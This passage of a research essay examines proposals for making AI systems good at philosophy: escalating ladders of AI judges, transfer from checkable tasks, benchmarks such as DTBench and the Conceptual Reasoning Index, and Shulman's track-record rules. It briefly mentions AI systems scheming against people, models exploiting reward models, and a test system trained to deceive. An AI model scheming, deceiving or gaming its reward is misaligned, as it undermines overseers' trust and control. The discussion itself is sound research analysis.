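Dai would prefer to train AI systems in some way that doesn't aim at plausibility, have an independent reason to expect them to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only as a test for errors. Plausibility is kept out of training for the same reason that teachers hide exam questions from students. If a system that never trained on people's approval produces an argument that seems absurd, this is some evidence that something has gone wrong. A system trained for approval will nearly always pass the test, so the result provides very little information.

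It is hard to train the system without rewarding ideas for seeming good. A system trained by imitation learns from what people found worth writing, and consistency checks reward one kind of plausibility. Philosophers working alone also keep the ideas that seem right and drop the others. On this view, some optimisation for how good an idea seems is unavoidable, and developers should worry mainly when the system searching for arguments is more capable than whoever judges them. Philosophers are about as clever when they criticise their own ideas as when they come up with them, but a rater judging a superintelligence's arguments would be less capable than the system.

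Rating arguments instead of conclusions weakens Dai's objection somewhat, because an argument needs more than general persuasiveness to score well on a rubric like LMCA's. The objection is strongest for arguments that rest on intuitions about imaginary cases and weakest for those whose flaws are close to logical errors.

### A ladder of judges

Replacing the judge regularly is one way to keep it as able as the writer. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers design tests and grade the first AI systems, and developers modify the systems to score better. If all goes well, these systems become somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers and grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage, the graders are supposed to judge the reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion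 can count as evidence of bad reasoning.

The proposal assumes that people and AI systems can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, for example, but few could have written it. If each generation of AI systems can recognise work slightly better than its own, it can train a successor slightly better than itself.

Motwani and colleagues tested a similar assumption for fiction, that a model can recognise better work than it typically produces. They had each model write several stories and choose its own favourite. GPT-5.2 judged these favourites to be better, on average, than single stories by the same model. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

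This is good evidence that the first steps of the ladder can work. It doesn't show that a model can judge work that is better than anything it could write, because the model chose among its own stories. The steps could perhaps be small enough for this not to matter. But measuring V and G requires an independent judge of quality, and a model that kept improving this way would eventually surpass every available judge. In philosophy, even the early steps are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted many counterexamples that people rejected, so its ability to recognise a good one was not clearly ahead of its ability to produce one.

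One commenter on Forethought's website said it was not at all obvious that people find recognising good philosophy easier than doing it. The Parfit example may exaggerate the difference, since today's readers have decades of discussion to help them. A philosopher might find it much harder to judge an equally good manuscript from an unknown author in an unfamiliar style. Forethought reports that Fin Moorhouse, in an interview with the blogger, was sceptical that AI systems evaluating one another would work as well as the plan requires.

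A small bias at the bottom could become a large one higher up. Suppose the philosophers choose the more technical of two equally good arguments 55% of the time. Their log-odds in favour of technical arguments are L₀ = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. By the formula for preference training, a writer that starts out neutral ends up with log-odds of L₀/β, where a smaller β means stronger training. If that writer then becomes the judge, and prefers technical arguments as often as it writes them, the log-odds after n generations are

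Lₙ = L₀ / βⁿ

With β = 0.5, they double every time:

| Generation | Preference for the more technical argument |
|---|---|
| Philosophers | 55% |
| First AI | 60% |
| Second AI | 69% |
| Third AI | 83% |
| Fourth AI | 96% |
| Fifth AI | 99.8% |

Each generation only strengthens a preference it inherited, so none makes a large mistake. With β = 1 the bias would stay at 55%. Weaker training would make it fade, but would also teach the writers less. The developers could also correct each judge before using it, though in this example they would have to remove at least half of the log-odds each time to stop the bias from growing.

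The philosophers could correct the judges for a bias they know about. For example, they could show each judge pairs of arguments that differ only in how technical they sound, and adjust the judge until it had no preference. They couldn't do the same for a mistaken intuition that all of them share, because it would look to them like good judgment.

In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote and judged the arguments, so training the writer also changed the judge. On pairs where the judge had a clear preference both before and after training, its agreement with people stayed at about 82%. But the share of pairs on which it had no clear preference, usually because its choice changed with the order of the arguments, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. The model therefore became more sensitive to order when judging, although the verdicts it gave as a writer became less so. This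 was only one short run with a small model, but it shows that training a model to write winning arguments can make it a worse judge.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that at some level models might stop being better at recognizing good arguments than at producing them, but would be a bit surprised if this advantage ended abruptly. But if the advantage shrank even a little with each generation while the judges' biases grew, later judges' grades could depend more on bias than on insight. Even without such biases, a judge grading competence could not decide between an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who reasoned equally well.

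Researchers could now test the lower part of a ladder, in which each generation of AI judges trains the next. Undergraduates would grade the first judges, and researchers would check whether later judges' ratings came closer to those of professional philosophers whose scores weren't used in training. If they did, that would be evidence that the ladder works, at least up to the professionals' level, while ratings that moved further away would be evidence against the plan at a level where people can still check it. Above that level, if an AI judge disagreed with the best human philosophers about an argument, they would have no independent way to tell whether it had noticed something they missed or had inherited a mistake.

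## Training on checkable problems and hoping the skill carries over

On the ladder that Bentham's Bulldog proposes, every judge ultimately depends on what human philosophers think good philosophy looks like. A developer who trains only on problems that a computer can check doesn't need those opinions. But the model must then apply what it learned to problems that nobody can check, and it is unclear how much of the skill will carry over. Checkable problems range from those close to philosophy, such as putting an argument into logical form, to those far from it, such as competition mathematics.

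### Putting arguments into logical form

Philosophers often restate an argument as a numbered list of premises and a conclusion, and sometimes translate each line into logical symbols. The philosopher Gregor Betz has been training language models to do this in a project called Argunauts, and describes one stage of it in *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025). One exercise uses a passage about Super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. A good answer looks roughly like this:

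1. Super PACs are reshaping the election system. ∃x(Rxa ∧ Fx)
2. Super PACs greatly increase their donors' power. ∀x(Fx → Gx)
3. If groups that greatly increase their donors' power are reshaping the election system, then organised money is gaining power in it. ∃x(Rxa ∧ Gx) → Ha
4. So organised money is gaining power in the election system. Ha

Here a is the election system, F means "is a Super PAC", G means "greatly increases its donors' power", R means "is reshaping" and H means "is a system in which organised money is gaining power". A program can check that the formulas are well formed, that the conclusion follows and that every premise is logically relevant. Betz wrote roughly forty checks for fourteen kinds of exercise. In some other exercises, the model marks the claims in a text or maps which claims support which. The hardest exercises combine several of these tasks, and the program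 also checks that the parts fit together.

The starting model, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, failed completely at some exercises, so a plain pass-or-fail reward would have taught it nothing about them. Betz therefore used the error messages from the checks to identify which wrong answers were better. Suppose a model answers "What is 8 × 7?" with "65" on one attempt and "Yes" on another. Both are wrong, but 65 is a number, so training can reinforce it as the better response to an instruction to avoid answers that aren't numbers. The model began to produce valid logical reconstructions after about 20 of the 128 rounds of training. It never learned the more complex combinations, such as marking up a text and giving a logical analysis that matches the markings.

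Betz then chatted with the trained model about a passage arguing that school uniforms reduce crime. The passage cites crime figures, such as a 34% fall in assaults in one Californian school district after uniforms became compulsory. The model first denied that the passage contained an argument. When Betz asked for the premises, it listed three about bullying and a sense of belonging, and left out the crime figures. Betz concluded that better results on the exercises do not translate directly into better conversations, and that the model probably needs a final stage of ordinary tuning. This was one conversation with a small model, but the skill did not carry over even to an informal request for much the same task.

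The checks also leave out most of what people argue about. Consider two short arguments about medical experiments on pigs:

- Pigs feel pain. If pigs feel pain, the experiments are wrong. So the experiments are wrong.
- The experiments lead to treatments. If they lead to treatments, they are permissible. So the experiments are permissible.

Both are valid and neither contains an irrelevant premise, so both would pass. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if all that is true, then so is my conclusion". The program also can't check whether a formula means the same as the sentence beside it, although Betz has other scores for things like how well the premises fit the source text.

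The exercise is still useful because it makes the disputed assumption explicit. Someone who reads only the passage on Super PACs may not notice that it depends on premise 3, but the reconstruction makes this hard to miss. A model that was good at this would help people see what they disagree about, even if it couldn't determine who was right.

### Decision theory with an answer key

Decision theory has many questions with correct answers. DTBench, a benchmark by Cooper and colleagues, has 407 of them in multiple-choice form. They concern situations where someone predicts the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority, and Emery Cooper independently checked them all. Another 130 questions record the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI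 explains that these have no objectively correct answers and don't count towards the score.

Newcomb's problem can produce both types of question. For example, one could ask how accurate the predictor has to be before people who take one box go home with more money on average than people who take both. If the predictor is right with probability p, the averages are equal when

1,000,000p = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

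which gives p = 0.5005. The predictor therefore has to be right slightly more than 50.05% of the time. One-boxers and two-boxers will agree on this number and still disagree about what to do.

By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. It can evidently work out what decision theories imply in complicated cases, a philosophical skill that many people find difficult. A model can have this skill without knowing which theory is right, just as a student can learn what Kant and Mill would each say about a lie without learning which of them to believe. Training on more questions like the 407 would not establish correct answers to the 130, because supporters of rival theories can give the same answers to all 407.

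### Extended reasoning and philosophical judgment

Most training on problems with checkable answers happens outside philosophy. Developers have used mathematics and programming problems to teach models to reason at length before they answer. If this skill carries over, models should judge philosophical arguments better when they reason at length first.

Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having ten pairs of models rate critiques from LMCA, their collection of expert-rated arguments. In each pair, one model used extended reasoning and the other didn't. The table gives the ranking error for six of the pairs, where lower is better and random ratings scored 0.173:

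| Model | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended reasoning helped in six of the ten pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, about ±0.02. Cooper and colleagues were a little surprised, because they believe longer reasoning can help with these ratings. Their best guess was that models learn extended reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

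The result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. The models without extended reasoning could still write a short analysis before giving their scores, as Claude Opus 4 did when it misjudged the critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, so the test measured only what longer reasoning added. Also, six of the pairs were a single model with its extended reasoning switched on or off. If training on mathematics had improved that model's judgment in general, both scores would have benefited, and the comparison wouldn't show it. The other four pairs were separate versions of a model. The reasoning version did better in three of them and worse in one, but again the differences were small.

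The results in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) look more favourable. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error was almost a quarter lower with reasoning than without it (0.050 against 0.065). But without reasoning, the model had to give a bare number, without even a short analysis. The improvement may come from writing down any thoughts at all, so it doesn't show that long reasoning has become more useful for philosophy since 2025. The test was also small, and the researchers averaged eight ratings without reasoning but only three with it. To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat the 2025 test on recent models and compare long reasoning with a short analysis.

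### A controlled study of transfer

Comparing finished products can't show which part of their training made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. Each version trained on 5,000 prompts. Some learned from mathematics problems with a program checking the answers. Others learned from open-ended chat requests, with a reward model scoring the replies, or from mathematics problems scored by the same reward model, which never saw the correct answers. The scores are percentages:

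| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skill carried over in both directions, but more from chat to mathematics. Training on chat gave the model 93% of the improvement on MATH500 that it got from training on checked mathematics. Training on checked mathematics gave it only 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 that it got from training on chat, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, scored about the same on chat as the version trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, even though it had trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many subjects.

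The study supports the hope that training on checkable problems improves other work, but also suggests that the improvement stops early. Chat is a poor stand-in for philosophy, however. Another language model judged the chat replies, and its judgments may have favored much the same qualities as the reward model. The untrained model started very low on chat, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to respond to a request at all. A model that already writes good essays may have less to gain from training on mathematics.

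Yin and colleagues also trained a model on an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both. The model did as well at mathematics as it had when trained on mathematics alone with the same reward model, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.3 to 54.0. A developer could similarly mix philosophical questions into ordinary training, but this would need a reward model for philosophy, which the model being trained could learn to exploit, as models do with other judges.

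### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Whatever the cause, AI systems have been getting better at the parts of philosophy that researchers can measure. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined three benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of it, and DTBench and the consistency benchmark ACCoRD make up 20% each. A score of 0 means random guessing. A perfect model would score about 85 on LMCA and 100 or close to it on the other two. The estimated ceiling is therefore

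0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on LMCA. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling after about another year.

The timing of recent progress fits the idea that skill carries over from checkable subjects. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index of general capabilities have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use extended reasoning. The Conceptual Reasoning Index also rose over this period, as we would expect if reasoning about mathematics improves reasoning about philosophy.

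Several other causes would produce the same rise. DTBench has an answer key, so part of the index measures checkable skill. If DTBench scores are rescaled in proportion, a model that goes from guessing to 98% gains about 19 points on the whole index without getting any better at judging arguments. Developers also made many other changes at the same time, such as training models on more text and tuning them with more human feedback, and either of these could help a model judge arguments. Models may also have become better at following long instructions, which would raise their LMCA scores because the rubric is long and detailed. Some developers also value skill at judging arguments for its own sake. Anthropic, for example, worked with Redwood Research on the index.

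Yin and colleagues' method could separate some of these causes. Researchers would train one copy of a model on mathematics, another on chat and a third on philosophical arguments, then test each on LMCA. If the copy trained on mathematics improved nearly as much as the one trained on arguments, that would be much better evidence of transfer than a rising trend among different companies' products.

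### A growing gap between checkable and open-ended work

AI systems could improve at philosophy every year while the gap between their performance in philosophy and in mathematics widens. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But when they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar finding from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2026, METR assessed agents as having significantly worse judgment than human experts, while public reports suggested they were exceptionally strong at problems where progress was easy to check.

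AI systems have improved very quickly on problems with checkable answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and tier 4 is its hardest level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4 in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A later model reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily, without a comparable jump.

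These numbers are on different scales, so comparing them directly doesn't measure the size of the gap. If most problems on a test are about equally hard, scores can jump from near zero to near perfect when models pass that level. A correlation with experts' ratings may rise slowly even while judgment improves a great deal. The distance between each score and its ceiling is more informative. Models have almost reached the ceiling on DTBench but were still well below it on LMCA and ACCoRD. LMCA also includes decision theory, so at least part of this gap lies within the same subject. Models can calculate what each theory recommends almost perfectly, but they are less good at telling whether an objection to a theory succeeds.

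Kapoor and colleagues' own example is less relevant to philosophy. An AI research project is long and messy, and an agent can fail because it mismanages an experiment or loses track of its plan. Rating one critique of a short text involves no experiments or long plans. AI systems may be weak at open-ended research for reasons that have little to do with the lack of verifiable answers.

### Philosophical skill by default

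Some people expect the gap to close without any special effort. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could happen, because becoming superintelligent may require a general ability to reason that would also work on philosophy, much as evolution gave people philosophical ability without selecting for it. The blogger also cites how much philosophical ability AI systems already have, but worries that general reasoning might bring only consistency, and says it could go either way.

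The pseudonymous writer williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, is much more doubtful that conceptual reasoning improves along with other capabilities. Williawa calls AI systems' relative weakness at conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", which suggests that a system could become far more capable elsewhere and still have the weakness. Williawa welcomes this, because the weakness may be part of what stops current systems from scheming against people, and would rather developers didn't try to fix it.

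The benchmark results fit neither view perfectly. General ability seems to bring a good deal of skill at judging arguments, though not in exact proportion. When Cooper and colleagues ranked models on LMCA in 2025, newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, larger models usually beat smaller ones, and the order resembled other rankings of general ability. These results are hard to reconcile with "almost orthogonal", at least as a description of models' overall scores. In August 2026, however, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model that was the company's best on many other benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Fable 5, for example, scored below Opus 5.

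Even a perfect match between the two would not test the harder part of the default claim, which is that a system far better than people at everything checkable will also find philosophical truths that people have missed. LMCA compares a model with human experts, so it can at most show the model catching up with them.

### Choosing rules of reasoning by their track record

Carl Shulman's proposal tries to make transfer more reliable by choosing in advance what should carry over. Instead of hoping that a model picks up good habits from mathematics, developers would write the habits down as rules and find out which ones work. Shulman explained the idea in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. It has roughly four steps:

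1. Write several sets of rules for reasoning, and train an AI system to follow each one.
2. Score the systems on questions with knowable answers, such as forecasts and scientific results.
3. Keep a set of rules that does well, preferably a small and simple one.
4. Ask the systems that follow those rules the questions that nobody can check.

Developers already have a method that could teach models rules about evidence. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write principles in ordinary language, and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. One of Shulman's examples of such a rule is to ask what one would conclude if the political sides in a dispute were reversed. This rule might correct the political bias that Deans-Browne and Singmann found in people's ratings of arguments.

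Some evidence from science suggests that a single rule can make a large difference. By Shulman's account, only about half of the results in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the studies, because researchers often choose how to analyse their data after seeing it. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before there are any results. Studies published this way seem to hold up about as often as their statistics imply. Journals could adopt the rule without knowing which findings were true, and later checks showed that it worked.

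The preference for small and simple sets in step 3 is meant to prevent cheating. A long enough list of rules could contain the answer to every test question and would be useless for anything else. Shulman also wants to test the rules by training an AI system to follow them while deceiving people. Good rules would make such a system fail but still let an honest one succeed. Researchers could also check whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 would have anticipated quantum mechanics, which would show whether its rules work on hard questions with little evidence.

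Shulman thinks that rules with such a record would probably do much better on difficult topics than people's present ways of thinking. Researchers could test part of this with existing benchmarks by ranking several sets of rules by their performance on forecasting and mathematics, then checking whether the same sets score highest on LMCA. A match would show that good habits carry over to judging arguments, at least by human experts' standards.

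### Two rules with the same record

The proposal fails if rules that do equally well on every checkable question disagree about the others. It is easy to construct such a pair. Suppose one AI system follows this rule:

*Follow the evidence. If no evidence could settle a conflict between a general principle and a judgment about a case, keep the principle.*

A second system follows the same rule, except that its version ends with "keep the judgment about the case". Evidence can settle the conflict on a checkable question, so the last part of the rule never applies and the two systems always give the same answer.

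Now ask both systems about medical experiments on pigs. Suppose both begin with these beliefs:

- Experimenting on a fatally ill newborn baby is wrong.
- A being that feels and understands at least as much as another deserves at least as much protection.
- Experimenting on pigs is permissible.

The factual evidence convinces both systems that a pig feels and understands at least as much as the baby. The three beliefs then contradict one another. Neither system will consider experimenting on the baby, so each has to give up either the general principle about protection or the judgment about pigs.

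| Question | Keeps the principle | Keeps the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5? | 533 | 533 |
| How accurate must Newcomb's predictor be for one-boxers to do better on average? | Over 50.05% | Over 50.05% |
| How likely is it that Iowa will grow more wheat next year than this year? | 60% | 60% |
| Are medical experiments on pigs permissible? | No | Yes |

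A developer could add ten million rows of checkable questions without finding a difference between the two rules. The developer couldn't pick the simpler rule either, because they are equally short. Deleting the last sentence from both would give a simpler rule, but a system without that sentence would still have to answer the question about the pigs. It would resolve the conflict between principles and cases by some habit it picked up in training, which would make the choice harder to see.

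A defender of the proposal could reply that real rules are rarely so neatly separated. Scientists also have to decide when to trust a general theory over a particular observation, and they eventually find out whether they were right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers kept the law, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers looked for another planet, but this time Newton's law was wrong. A system could learn from thousands of such episodes how far to trust a theory. But those episodes concern observations, and a feeling that an experiment is permissible may be reliable or unreliable for different reasons than an observation is. Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar worry, that success in checkable subjects may mostly depend on finding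 simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

The developer could also test the rules on moral questions that almost everyone now regards as settled. Nearly everyone rejects average utilitarianism because of its verdict on the world full of agony. That example favours keeping the judgment about the case over the principle. But many people once felt sure that women did not belong in certain professions, and the principle of equal treatment turned out to be a better guide. The test would therefore favour whichever rule fit more of the developer's examples.

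Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the systems with the best records, so that no single set of rules decides everything. Combining the two systems above would give an even split on the pigs, which is close to the disagreement among people that the proposal was meant to overcome. The blogger still considers it arguably the most promising plan, and doubts that anything else could give us more assurance.

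Shulman's examples suggest where this approach would help most. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession sometimes argued that women did not want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Many moral disputes have depended on equally weak factual claims, and well-tested rules of reasoning would expose them. In the pig question, such rules could show how often the experiments lead to treatments, whether other methods would work as well, and perhaps how much a pig suffers. Some people on each side would probably change their minds after learning this. The rest would still have to choose between the principle and the judgment.
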